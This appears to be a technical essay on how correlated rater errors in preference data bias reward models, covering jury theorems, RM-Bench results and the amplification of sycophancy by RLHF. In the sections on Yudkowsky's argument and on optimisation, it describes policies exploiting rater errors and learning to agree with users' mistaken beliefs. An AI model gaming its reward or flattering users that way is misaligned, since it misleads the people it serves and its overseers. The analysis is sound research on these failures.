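# Correlated rater error in preference data for reward models, and random-label baselines for detecting it

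## Preference labels, reward models and the meanings of "worse than chance"

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. Developers build one when they want good responses but cannot write down a rule for what makes a response good. They show people, called raters, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train the reward model to predict the raters' answers, then train a language model to write responses that score well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

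Collecting more labels averages out raters' mistakes if the raters err independently, but if they share mistakes, more labels only make the wrong answer look better supported. On part of the data, the labels can then be wrong more often than coin flips. To get a random-label baseline for comparison, researchers run the same training and testing procedure on labels drawn at random and see how much of the original result remains.

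### From a comparison to a score

In the user study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people read a query with two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The researchers discarded 151 of the 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, with no middle option, so the rater has to pick a side. Before training, nearly everyone discards how strong each preference was and keeps only a preference pair: a prompt, a response marked "chosen" and a response marked "rejected".

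To turn pairs into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the usual form. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r1 − r2)))

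A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and training adjusts it to make this loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. If many raters judge the same pair and a share q of them prefer response 1, the loss is lowest when r1 − r2 equals log(q / (1 − q)), which is +0.85 if 70% prefer response 1 and −0.41 if only 40% do. Minimizing the loss therefore fits the model to the raters' frequencies, regardless of which response is in fact better.

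The last step uses the reward model's scores, either to train the language model or to choose among its responses. In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model they started with. Best-of-N avoids the compute needed for training. It samples N responses without updating the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods use the score as a stand-in for quality. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list the idea that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour as an assumption of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

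### When a label is an error

Lambert begins the lecture by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, is better. Raters who disagree about the poems have not made a mistake. A label can be wrong only if there is a reference answer to compare it with, either a fact that someone can check, such as the answer to a sum, or the verdict of experts who have examined the pair.

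Much preference data has no single correct label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued against treating all variation in labels as noise, since some questions have several plausible answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) categorizes the reasons raters disagree about pairs of AI responses. Many are matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be, how to format it, or how to word a refusal.

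*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three responses to each prompt and three people judging them. On 85 of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. The paper's leading example is the year of independence, which is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for Malaysia as a larger state. The example is persuasive, but the count is less persuasive because random judgments would have produced nearly the same result. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern, compared with the 79% observed. The argument that these prompts really had more than one acceptable response therefore has to rest on the participants' written justifications.

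Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, worry about the opposite case, where a label reflects no preference. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is in front of them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that disagreement is mostly random error only when raters understand the criterion the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. In data on harmful content, dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

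The stability of preference labels is easy to test by having raters judge the same pairs twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten participants, three days apart. Participants chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Disagreement with a slight preference is therefore weak evidence that another rater is wrong.

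Researchers have tried to separate error from taste without an outside authority. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts only logical contradictions as errors and treats differences in how harshly people grade the losing response as legitimate. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which concerns labels for whether one sentence follows from another, identifies errors by having raters give reasons for their labels and later judge whether those reasons hold up. This works well for slips, but it cannot catch mistakes that the rater sincerely believes. Those are the mistakes a whole panel is likely to share, and catching them requires a reference answer from outside the panel.

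### Random, systematic and correlated error

Random error does not depend on the content of a pair. For example, a rater might misclick on one pair in twenty. Systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt or the response, as when a rater in a hurry assumes that the longer answer is more thorough.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates both noisy and biased raters. The true quality of a response is a weighted sum of its features, w·x. A noisy rater compares the true qualities of two responses and adds a new random number each time, so a large enough panel of such raters will get the pair right. A biased rater compares (w + μv)·x, where v is a fixed direction and μ is the strength of the bias. If this rater gets a pair wrong, it does so every time, and adding more raters with the same v and μ would not correct the error.

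That unanimity is an extreme case of correlated error, in which different raters make mistakes on the same pairs more often than they would if their errors were independent. If a response cites a court case that does not exist and none of ten raters looks it up, all ten may prefer that response to an honest one without citations. Systematic errors often, but not always, produce correlated ones. *Diverging Preferences* notes that labels favour long answers in aggregate while individuals frequently disagree about length, and biases in opposite directions partly cancel. Errors can also be correlated without any describable feature behind them, since every rater can get the same trick question wrong.

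Raters' preference for longer responses does harm only when the longer response is worse. Pairs in which the worse response has the feature that attracts raters are called conflict pairs.

### Five things that can be worse than chance

With two responses to choose from, a coin matches the reference answer half the time. "Worse than chance" can then refer to any of these:

1. One rater's labels match the reference answers less than half the time on some group of pairs.
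2. The majority label of a panel does so.
3. The labels of the whole dataset do so.
4. The trained reward model ranks pairs against the reference answers more often than with them.
5. The policy is worse after optimisation than it was before.

The meanings of "worse than chance" are easy to confuse, and one can hold without the others. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 100 of them conflict pairs. Each rater is right 40% of the time on the conflict pairs and 80% of the time on the rest, and within each group the raters err independently. With one rater per pair, the dataset is 76% accurate. A majority vote of five raters raises overall accuracy to 88% but lowers accuracy on the conflict pairs from 40% to 32%. Anyone who looks only at overall accuracy will miss that decline.

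Saying that a whole dataset has label accuracy below 50% is a much stronger claim than saying that part of it does. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%. Even the top of that range is no worse than chance, and the estimates don't come from comparing labels with reference answers. A dataset clearly below 50% would be less of a problem than one at 50%, because flipping every label would bring it above 50%. But when the bad labels are in an unidentified tenth of the data, nobody knows which ones to flip.

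The reward model can be more or less accurate than its labels. In the example, it might learn that longer is better, rank the conflict pairs wrongly, and still do well on a random sample of pairs. Or it might generalise from the other 900 pairs and get the conflict pairs right even though most of their own labels were wrong. Developers who test it only on further labels from the same raters will have trouble telling which has happened, because a model that has learned the raters' errors does better on that test than one that has not.

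The reward model's accuracy also doesn't determine the quality of the policy. Lambert calls this an objective mismatch, because training makes the reward model good at classifying preferences, while developers want a good policy. Conflict pairs were a tenth of the data in the example, but they will become far more common if the policy learns to write long, padded responses, and a respectable average accuracy then offers little protection. But a reward model that is below chance on conflict pairs may still improve a policy that seldom writes the kind of response the reward model misjudges.

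### The dispute over regular errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the pessimistic case in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner that predicts human labels as well as possible will therefore predict the errors too, and a more able learner will predict them more accurately. A system that then searches for high scores will find cases where the raters make mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them. One can doubt that conclusion and still accept the earlier steps. The Bradley-Terry loss fits the claim that a learner will predict the raters' errors, because its target is the raters' frequencies.

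Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) sets a pessimist, Doomimir, against an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia finds the argument plausible as philosophy but cannot reconcile it with experiments. Networks that read handwritten digits still do well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label stays slightly ahead of the most common wrong one. (For preference pairs, one correct label and twenty coin flips would give a label accuracy of 52%.) Simplicia therefore asks why biased ratings should reduce performance by more than a little. Simplicia also points out that a wrong lesson can be easy to correct. A game-playing program had learned to run to the right, where the coin always was, instead of learning to get the coin, and moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. By analogy, a modest number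 of correctly labelled conflict pairs might break the link between length and reward.

In the comments under the dialogue, Davis, still writing as Simplicia, added that language models get most of their abilities from training on text, and that human feedback only adjusts them, with a penalty for changing them too much. An argument about perfect learning and perfect maximisation may therefore not describe any system that people train.

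A critic in the same comments replied that the digit experiments miss the point, because the correct label in them was never less common than a wrong one, while item 20 concerns cases where most raters choose wrongly. A defender answered that an error raters make often, but not most of the time, is also regular and easy to describe. If Yudkowsky were right, such errors should have done more damage as they became more frequent, but they did little over a wide range of frequencies. The critic expected this, because a network outputs its most probable answer, so the errors have little visible effect until the wrong label becomes the most common.

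Another commenter made the point with playing cards, in an example slightly altered here. Every card in a deck reads 0, and someone replaces a third of them with 1s. If the replacements fall at random, the best prediction for any card is still 0, and a program that learns this will predict the original deck perfectly. If every third card is replaced, the program can learn the pattern "0, 0, 1", and it will then be wrong on a third of the original deck, even though the share of bad labels is the same as in the random case.

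The critic also argued that when raters reward a falsehood that nearly everyone believes, or citations that nobody checks, developers who test the system with more human ratings will not notice the problem. Simplicia had been hopeful because researchers can study these systems now and fix what goes wrong. The critic replied that researchers can fix only the failures they detect, and that detecting this kind requires an evaluation better than the labels used for training.

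Both sides accept that a network can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the correct label remains the most common. They disagree about how often raters prefer the wrong response in a pattern that a network can learn, and about whether a network trained on such labels reproduces the pattern or generalises past it.

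## Theory: when shared errors make the majority label wrong

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often the majority of a jury reaches the right verdict. The same calculation applies to a panel of raters who all label one preference pair, with the majority's choice as the final label. Suppose the panel has k raters, k is odd, each rater is right with probability p, and the raters err independently. The majority is then right with probability

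M(k, p) = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here j is the number of raters who are right, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters out of k. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three raters, 73% with nine and 85% with 25, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. When raters are more accurate, a much smaller panel is enough. With 13 raters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983, *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*).

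The theorem also works in reverse. If p is below 50%, enlarging the panel makes the majority less accurate, and its accuracy tends to zero. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three raters, 27% with nine and 15% with 25. At exactly 50%, a panel of any size does no better than a coin flip. Both directions follow from the law of large numbers. As the panel grows, the share of raters who are right approaches p, and the majority is right when that share is above one half. Adding raters therefore makes the label more likely to match what most people in the pool would choose, whether or not that choice is right.

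Condorcet also assumed that all raters are equally accurate, but dropping this assumption changes the result much less than dropping independence. In a large panel of independent raters, it is enough for their average accuracy to be above 50%. Small panels can deviate slightly from this rule. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three voters with accuracies of 72%, 72% and 0%, whose average is 48% but whose majority is right 52% of the time. With accuracies of 100%, 28% and 28%, the average is 52% but the majority is right only 48% of the time.

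### What correlation does to a majority

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters who do not influence one another may still be statistically dependent. They see the same evidence, share concepts and methods, and may work in the same noise or heat. Similarly, two raters in different cities read the same pair of responses under the same guidelines, and the same invented citation can fool both. If one rater gets the pair wrong, the pair is more likely to be misleading, so the other rater is more likely to get it wrong too.

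Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced two models of dependence that apply both to juries and to machines that work as long as most of their components do. Later writers on juries took up the idea of an opinion leader, who is right with probability p. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently, also with probability p of being right. For raters, the leader could be a sentence in the guidelines that points to the right response on some pairs and the wrong one on others.

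A voter's overall accuracy in this model is πp + (1 − π)p = p, so copying makes errors coincide without making them more frequent. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) derives a correlation of π² between two voters' errors. Their votes are linked only when both copy the leader, which happens with probability π².

Even a small correlation can greatly affect the majority. Grofman and colleagues take p = 60% and π = 20%, which gives a correlation of only 0.04. Each voter is right with probability 68% when the leader is right and 48% when the leader is wrong, so the majority of a large panel almost certainly matches the leader. The majority is therefore right 60% of the time, no more often than a single voter. Karge gives a condition under which large panels still become reliable. For these voters, it requires π to be below one sixth, or the correlation to be below about 0.028, so that enough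 voters judge for themselves to outvote a mistaken leader.

In this model, correlation reduces the benefit of extra labels, but the majority is still at least as accurate as a single voter, provided p is above 50%.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates a different kind of dependence, in which a hidden variable shared by all advisers makes some questions harder than others. Each adviser is right 70% of the time. If 14 advisers were independent, they would all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right, they are all wrong on about one in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 67. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the advisers were independent. Under the same assumptions, the majority of a very large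 panel would still be more accurate than one adviser, with about 88% of questions right at a correlation of 0.2 and 77% at 0.5.

Krishna Ladha asked in 1992 how much correlation a majority can stand, whatever its source. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result as a lower bound:

P(majority is right) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

Here d is the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the panel, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. Positive correlation raises the variance and so weakens the guarantee. For a large panel whose members all have accuracy p and whose errors all have pairwise correlation ρ, the bound becomes

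(p − 1/2)² / ((p − 1/2)² + ρp(1 − p))

If raters are right 64% of the time, the bound is above 50% as long as the correlation ρ is below about 0.085. At higher correlations, the majority might still do well, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is right more than half the time. Arrhenius and Markström note that the majority's true accuracy is sometimes far above the bound.

### Two populations with the same accuracy and the same correlation

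The bound is loose because average accuracy and pairwise correlations do not fully determine how often the majority is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, writes the problem as a system of equations. Nine voters can produce 512 patterns of right and wrong votes, and the majority's accuracy depends on the probabilities of those patterns. The nine accuracies, the 36 correlations and the requirement that probabilities sum to one give only 46 equations for these 512 unknowns. Many sets of probabilities usually fit, and they can give the majority different accuracies.

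It helps to describe the pairs instead of the raters. For each preference pair, let a be the share of all available raters who would get it right. A developer draws k raters at random from this large pool, so for any one pair their errors are independent and each is right with probability a. All the correlation comes from differences between pairs. Three quantities then follow:

- The average accuracy of a rater, p, is the average of a over all pairs.
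- The error correlation, ρ, is the variance of a divided by p(1 − p). Two raters are both right on a pair with probability a², so the covariance of their errors is the average of a² minus p², which is the variance of a.
- The accuracy of the majority in a very large panel is the share of pairs on which a is above 50%, plus half the share on which a is exactly 50%.

The last of these is Condorcet's theorem applied to each pair separately, and it agrees with the limit that the *Jury Theorems* entry gives for votes with common causes. It depends only on whether more than half of raters get each pair right, so a pair that 51% get right counts as much as one that everybody gets right.

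Now take two imaginary populations of raters.

In **Population A**, every rater is right on 40% of pairs. On each of the other 60%, each rater has a 40% chance of being right. Let a be the chance that a rater is right on a given pair. Its average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%. The average of a² is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.496, so the variance of a is 0.496 − 0.64² = 0.0864. Dividing by 0.64 × 0.36 gives an error correlation of 0.375.

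**Population B.** Each rater is right 5.2% of the time on 20% of pairs and 78.7% of the time on the other 80%. Average accuracy is 0.2 × 0.052 + 0.8 × 0.787, which is again 64%. The variance of a is again 0.0864 after rounding, so the error correlation is again 0.375.

A correlation of that size is plausible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges on a test of textual inference. Agreement rates would not distinguish the two populations, because two randomly chosen raters agree on 71% of pairs in both.

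For a panel of k raters, the majority's accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × M(k, 0.4) in Population A and 0.2 × M(k, 0.052) + 0.8 × M(k, 0.787) in Population B. For comparison, the table includes independent raters who are right 64% of the time on every pair.

| Raters per pair | Independent raters | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 70% | 61% | 71% |
| 9 | 81% | 56% | 78% |
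| 25 | 93% | 49% | 80% |
| Limit | 100% | 40% | 80% |

In Population A, the majority label becomes less accurate with every two raters added, and with 23 or more raters it is wrong more than half the time. In Population B, collecting nine labels per comparison instead of one raises accuracy by 14 percentage points. With three raters per comparison, Population B does slightly better than independent raters of the same average accuracy, so positive correlation does not always make the majority label less accurate.

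The populations differ in the share of pairs on which most raters are wrong, which is 60% in Population A and 20% in Population B. In Population A, four raters in ten still judge the difficult pairs correctly, but they are always narrowly outvoted. In Population B, nearly all raters are wrong on the bad pairs, so few correct judgements are outvoted there, and enough remain to make the majority label correct on all the other pairs.

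In Population B, as with the conflict pairs in the earlier example, voting makes the labels on the bad fifth of pairs worse even as overall accuracy rises. A single rater is right on these pairs 5.2% of the time, and a majority of three only 0.8% of the time. If the worse response in these pairs is, say, the longer one, the labels in the finished dataset will favour length more consistently than any single rater's labels did.

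### How bad the majority can get

The raters' average accuracy limits how often the majority label can be wrong. Suppose most raters are wrong on a share w of the pairs. Average accuracy is highest when just under half of the raters are right on those pairs and all of them are right on the rest, so it must be below 1 − w/2. The majority label of a very large panel can therefore be wrong on more than half of all pairs, which is worse than chance, only if average accuracy is below 75%. If raters are right 80% of the time, the majority label can still be wrong on nearly 40% of pairs. If they are right 64% of the time, the share of wrong majority labels can be anything from zero to almost 72%.

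Some theorists are more hopeful about large panels. In *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) prove a theorem under which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". The version in *Jury Theorems* requires voters to tend towards competence, which means that, for any margin, their accuracy is above 50% by that margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. For example, if their accuracy is 40% on some share of the questions, it must be 60% on at least as large a share.

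Population A breaks this condition because accuracy is 40% on most pairs and never 60%. Population B also breaks it, with accuracy of 5.2% on a fifth of pairs and never 94.8%, yet its majority label still becomes more accurate as raters are added, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It may well hold for ordinary questions, where people have some idea of the answer and misleading questions are rare. It is harder to defend for a dataset assembled from difficult comparisons.

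*Jury Theorems* makes the related point that people's average accuracy depends on which questions are included. People are probably right more often than not over a broad range of questions, but probably wrong on the narrower set where the evidence is misleading. The same raters could be well above 50% accuracy on everyday prompts and below it on pairs of polished answers that differ only in a subtle error. Accuracy measured on one set of prompts does not carry over to another, and neither does the theorem's conclusion that adding raters helps.

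### The effective number of raters

People often describe the effect of correlation by saying that a panel of nine raters is equivalent to two or three independent ones. The formula for this equivalence comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to correct for people in the same household or district giving similar answers.

Let X be 1 if a rater is right and 0 if not. The variance of X is p(1 − p). If k raters judge a pair and their errors are independent, the share of them who are right has variance p(1 − p)/k. If every two raters have error correlation ρ, each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of raters adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the share:

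variance of the share = p(1 − p) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

A panel of independent raters would have the same variance if its size were

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of raters is k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As k grows, it approaches a limit of 1/ρ. For Populations A and B the limit is 2.7, and panels of 3, 9 and 25 raters have effective numbers of 1.7, 2.25 and 2.5. The derivation assumes that all raters are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. In practice, people use the average correlation in the formula, as Kohli does for AI judges.

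The formula is a good guide to how precisely a set of labels measures the raters' average accuracy. Suppose a developer can afford 900 labels on pairs with known answers. Nine labels on each of 100 pairs would give an estimate only as precise as one from 225 independent judgements, because the nine raters on a pair tend to be right or wrong together. One label on each of 900 pairs would give an estimate as precise as one from 900 independent judgements.

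The effective number of raters is a poor guide to whether the majority is right. With nine raters, Populations A and B both have an effective number of 2.25, but the majority is right 56% of the time in A and 78% in B. Both figures fall outside the range one might expect from 2.25 independent raters with 64% accuracy, since the majority is right 64% of the time with one such rater and 70% with three. The majority's accuracy can also keep changing after the effective number has nearly reached its ceiling. In Population A, going from 25 raters to an unlimited number adds less than 0.2 to the effective number but lowers the majority's accuracy from 49% to 40%.

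The reason is that the formula measures spread around the average, and a panel can be very precise and still wrong. On any single difficult pair in Population A, the raters are independent, so adding raters makes the panel's verdict more likely to match the majority view of the pool, which is wrong.

### The rater-state hypothesis

The examples so far treat the pool's beliefs as fixed, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that they may shift with working conditions. A few vendors handle much of the labelling work, and their staff can share a region, a schedule and exposure to upsetting material. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If many raters are under the same strain, their preferences would shift in the same direction.

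Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review harmful posts. Nobody has shown that strain altered the labels in any preference dataset or measured how strongly it would correlate raters' judgements.

Their model is simple. Let p0 be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers a given response. Strain changes this probability by δ, and a fraction f of all labels come from strained raters. The overall probability is then

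p0 + f · δ

If a fifth of labels come from strained raters and strain moves the probability by 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 3 points. Correlation between raters neither causes this shift nor makes it larger, but it does make the shift harder to measure precisely. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 shows that they give only as much precision as about 48 independent raters.

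A shift of 3 points changes the majority label only where raters were already almost evenly split, which is a minority of pairs. But an average shift of 3 points can hide a larger effect on some pairs, for the same reason that Populations A and B differ. Suppose 60% of unstrained raters prefer the better response, and strain lowers this to 45%. If one in five raters on every pair is strained, 57% of each pair's labels are correct, and the majority label from a large panel is correct on every pair. If instead one vendor's strained staff provide all the labels for a fifth of the pairs, average accuracy is still 57%, but the majority label from a large panel is wrong on that fifth. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by spreading each pair's labels across vendors and weeks, even without knowing whether strain has any effect.

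Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. Only one is directly about raters, that their preference for unconditional validation grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that labelling companies keep private. The other four concern finished models:

- Models should show the validating style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
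- Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of their replies to distressed users on validation, and less on redirecting them towards help or solutions.
- On borderline prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models should lean towards emotional support over formulaic refusals.

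These predictions are weaker tests, because a company could produce the same pattern by deliberately training a warm chatbot or by writing a suitable system prompt. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on 200 prompts. It would show whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether that style comes from tired or distressed people.

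Rater-level data could count against the hypothesis more directly. If raters' preferences stay stable over a session and over months, after accounting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines, strain has little to explain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest comparing raters under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. The experiment would be most informative on pairs with reference answers, because researchers could then check whether stress pushes the share of correct raters below one half, which is when a change in preference matters most to the majority label.

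## Theory: what reward models and optimisation do with shared errors

A majority vote can turn a common error into a consistent one. Training a reward model can do the same even when every pair has only one label, because the model pools the labels of similar pairs.

Suppose raters are drawn to a confident tone. In every pair, one response is better and one, possibly the same one, sounds more confident. Being better adds 1 to the log-odds that a rater picks a response, and sounding more confident adds 1.5. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is the score gap that gives p in a Bradley-Terry model.

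- If the better response also sounds more confident, the log-odds in its favour are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and raters pick it 92% of the time.
- In a conflict pair, the log-odds in favour of the better response are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and raters pick it 38% of the time.

If 20% of the pairs are conflict pairs, 81% of all the labels are correct.

A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by giving a response 1 point for being better and 1.5 points for sounding confident. In every conflict pair, the worse response then gets 1.5 points and the better one gets 1. The labels on conflict pairs were right 38% of the time, but the reward model ranks every one of these pairs wrongly, because a ranking depends only on which response scores higher.

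The bias is hard to detect from overall accuracy, since the reward model ranks 80% of all pairs correctly and the labels were 81% accurate. In a test on new labels from the same raters, the biased reward model would score higher than a model that scored quality alone, agreeing with 86% of the labels instead of 81%.

More labels only make the estimates of the 1 and the 1.5 more precise. With 25 labels on conflict pairs, there is about a 10% chance that more than half are right by luck, in which case the fitted model would rank these pairs correctly. With 101 labels, the chance is below 1%.

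A developer who knew that tone should not count could recover quality from the labels by subtracting the 1.5 points. But no number of labels would let the developer learn that tone should not count, because raters with good reasons to value a confident tone would produce exactly the same data.

If the bias were 0.9 instead of 1.5, raters would be right on 52% of conflict pairs, and the fitted model would rank all of those pairs correctly. Simplicia found the same tolerance for wrong labels in the digit experiments. This tolerance is less reassuring once a policy writes the responses, because features such as length can vary in amount. A response with twice as much of the feature would gain 1.8 points, enough to outweigh its lower quality.

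### Pairs in which style favours the wrong answer

Real reward models make this kind of mistake. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested one on answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score to 4.66.

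RM-Bench is a set of such comparisons. For chat prompts, Liu and colleagues put factual errors into correct answers and had people check the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several attempts at each problem and used known answers and test programs to find a correct and an incorrect one. A fourth part covers safety, with refusals and harmful answers. They then used a language model to get each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three correct and three incorrect versions give nine comparisons per prompt. In the Easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate, which makes them conflict pairs by construction.

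Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward, one of the best, was right on 70.1% of comparisons on average but on only 46.6% of the Hard ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The Hard comparisons are extreme. In the chat part, the short correct answers average about 40 tokens (pieces of words) and the formatted incorrect ones 489. Some readers might reasonably prefer a long answer with one error to a single correct sentence, but the benchmark's labels depend only on correctness.

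Newer results vary with the training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on Skywork's 2024 preference data, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how each training pair affected performance on the three kinds of comparison, reweighted the pairs and trained again.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
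| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The first row fits the confident-tone example surprisingly well. As log-odds, the three accuracies are 1.96, 0.88 and −0.31, almost evenly spaced, as if correctness contributed about 0.9 and style added or subtracted about 1.1. Reweighting cut the effect of style to about 0.4 and hardly changed overall accuracy. However, Wang and colleagues derived the weights from RM-Bench itself, and accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

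Reward models can therefore avoid scoring below chance, and current ones can do better than 42.4%. Wang and colleagues report that the models most robust to length and formatting come from a much larger effort, which selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million. RM-Bench was still in use in November 2026, when *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) paired it with the older RewardBench, which rarely exposes this weakness.

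These results don't show how much of the bias comes from human raters. Wang and colleagues note that the chosen response is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, but longer responses may often deserve to win, and the Skywork data is largely synthetic. The training method also matters, even when the labels stay the same. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, added a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch summing to roughly zero. With the same labels, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5% over the plain Bradley-Terry loss. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on a chat benchmark.

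### How optimisation amplifies a biased score

A reward model's error does more damage if the policy can produce more of the responses that the model overrates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. A response can agree or correct the user, and there is some evidence that human raters favour agreement.

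They start from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model writes response y with probability π₀(y), and the reward model gives y the score r(y), the trained policy writes it with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Here β is the strength of optimisation, which grows as developers weaken the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Let A(y) be 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

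change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. The formula can also be written as

change in agreement = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) over agreeing and correcting responses.

Suppose, using the scores from the confident-tone example, that every agreeing response scores 1.5 and every correction scores 1, which means that 62% of raters prefer agreement. If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, the trained policy does so 41% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 4. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the rate at β = 4 is 7%. Optimisation raises the rate less in the second case because the factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model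 almost never makes the mistake.

Best-of-N can have an even stronger effect. In this example, any agreeing response outscores any correction, so the selected response agrees with the user unless all N samples are corrections. Agreement rises from 30% to 76% with 4 samples and to 99.7% with 16, even though 38% of raters did not share the preference for agreement.

Scores usually vary within each group, and Shapira and colleagues give a general formula for that case:

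change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero except for the highest-scoring responses, so the outcome depends on which kind of response is more common among them.

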